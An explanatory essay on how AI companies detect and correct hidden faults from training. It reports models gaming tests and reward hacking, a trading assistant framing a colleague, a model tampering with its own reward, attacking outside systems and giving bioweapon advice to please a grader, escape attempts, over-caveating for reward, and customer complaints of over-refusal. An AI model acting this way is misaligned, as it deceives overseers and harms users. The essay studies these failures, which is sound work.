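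Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download. They changed the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct programs would fail. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour into an index. In one of these measures, an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules.

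| Training | Misbehaviour index (higher is worse) |
|---|---|
| Learned to cheat, no remedy | 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs |
| Learned to cheat with inoculation prompts | About the same as models that never learned to cheat |
| Read documents approving of cheating, then learned to cheat | 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs |

The last row covers a different remedy. Before the coding tasks, the researchers trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model seemed to absorb the idea. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it when challenged and approved of its own cheating, so a developer who checked the remedy by questioning the model would have concluded that it had worked. But once the model had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents.

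Other experiments have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues, whom Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. Researchers have also trained models to cheat on a wide range of coding tasks and seen almost no misbehaviour outside situations with a score to win. How far cheating spreads therefore seems to depend on the model and the training.

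Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test closer to the company's real training. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of its own training environments in which a model had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations based partly on that summer's incidents, the resulting model attacked outside companies' systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor the public Claude models that Anthropic tested behaved nearly as badly.

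When there was no obvious grader, however, the deliberately trained model behaved well, and ordinary alignment tests gave little sign of what it would do in the simulations. Companies therefore have reason to treat the coding cheats that customers complain about as a warning of faults that customers will not see. The warning is useful only if the company repairs the training that produced the cheating, because removing only the cheats that customers notice would remove the warning and might leave its cause in place.

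### What a rollback leaves behind

Anthropic has shown that it can reverse some hidden faults before a model reaches users. In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, it noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also adding too many caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a version that had not yet learned these habits.

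This was a cleaner correction than OpenAI's return to GG, an older GPT-4o that still flattered people. Anthropic caught the habits early and had a good version from a few days before. If it had caught them after three months, it would have had to choose between losing three months of work and trying to train the habits away. Training them away would have left it less certain whether the habits were gone or only harder to see.

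Restoring an older model also doesn't undo what the newer one has done. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Retraining or withdrawing the agents would not retrieve copies that strangers have saved. Similarly, if a model with a hidden fault writes code and training data for a company, as Anthropic's Model 2 did for ordinary purposes, the company may still be using that work after it withdraws the model.

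### Whether the correction can keep up

Flattery harmed people gradually, so a correction that took three days could still prevent most of the damage. But an agent can do serious damage in a single task, before anyone has read the transcript, so the correction has to come before the action. After the July incidents, Anthropic built software that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This should be fast enough, but it works only on actions the software can detect, and AI executives told Mills that models often find techniques nobody had thought of.

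Companies also have to review training environments as fast as they make them. If a company makes 100 a week but can review only 80, its backlog grows by 20 a week. After 16 weeks, it would have to stop making new ones for a month to clear the backlog. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could review them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs.

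The freeze is evidence that a company can slow down to make corrections that have fallen behind, and Anthropic chose to do so months before it discovered the July incidents. But the repair was incomplete. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the monitoring software as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the incidents but does not consider them the only cause.

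### What employees told Axios

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some believed researchers could solve the problem. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. People with direct knowledge of the risks feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

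OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still to come, and that the company might hold back even when this was costly. The spokesperson pointed to the company's recent delay in pre-training. In their responses, neither company disputed the employees' description of the models.

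The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people cannot show how common their view is among thousands of staff, but they are among the few people who know anything about these models. Their account partly supports the optimists, because it means a fault can be invisible to users but well known inside the company. However, OpenAI could respond to flattery by restoring an older model and then training against a fault it could measure. The people who spoke to Axios said researchers had not yet found a technical way to control the most advanced models. Noticing the problem does not help much if the only correction is to stop using a model the company wants to use.

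### Does the fear of ruin help?

Commercial pressure to leave a fault alone should be weaker when the fault could destroy the company. Flattery may have increased ChatGPT's use, but a model that caused a disaster could bring lawsuits, new laws and the loss of every large customer. Some recent decisions fit this argument. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. In August, according to Axios, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities outstripped its safety work. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

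Fear of ruin gives a company only limited reason to take precautions, however, because the company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could take a precaution that lowers the chance of a disaster this year from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent. If the disaster would wipe out the company, the precaution is worth $1 billion to its shareholders. If the disaster would also do $5 trillion of damage to everyone else, the precaution is worth $11 billion in total. If the precaution costs $2 billion, taking it would therefore leave shareholders worse off, even though its total benefit is much larger than its cost.

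Businesses also pay for reliability, which gives developers a reason to fix faults that turn up in customers' daily work, such as agents that exceed their instructions. It gives them less reason to fix the kind of failure Anthropic found in its cybersecurity tests, which the company thinks unlikely in ordinary use. Customers will hardly notice such a fault, but they do notice safeguards that get in their way. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models in September partly in response to complaints that they refused too much. The complaints may have been justified, but customers can report unnecessary refusals much more easily than attacks that a refusal prevented.

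Rare failures barely affect revenue until they happen. In the example above, the company that skips the precaution every year has a 98.5 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster for five years, compared with 99.5 per cent for the company that takes it. Their accounts would probably show only that the careless company had spent less and released its products sooner.

Competition rewards that speed. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute with Anthropic, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but the episode showed other companies how quickly a competitor can take over a customer. Marks, a critic of the industry quoted by Fortune (2026), says companies keep building because of commercial pressure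 and the fear that "less responsible" competitors will get ahead, and that researchers can nudge models towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, makes a similar argument. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he does not believe Anthropic is cutting corners on safety now, but he worries that even a careful company could come to accept greater risks if the alternative were falling behind.
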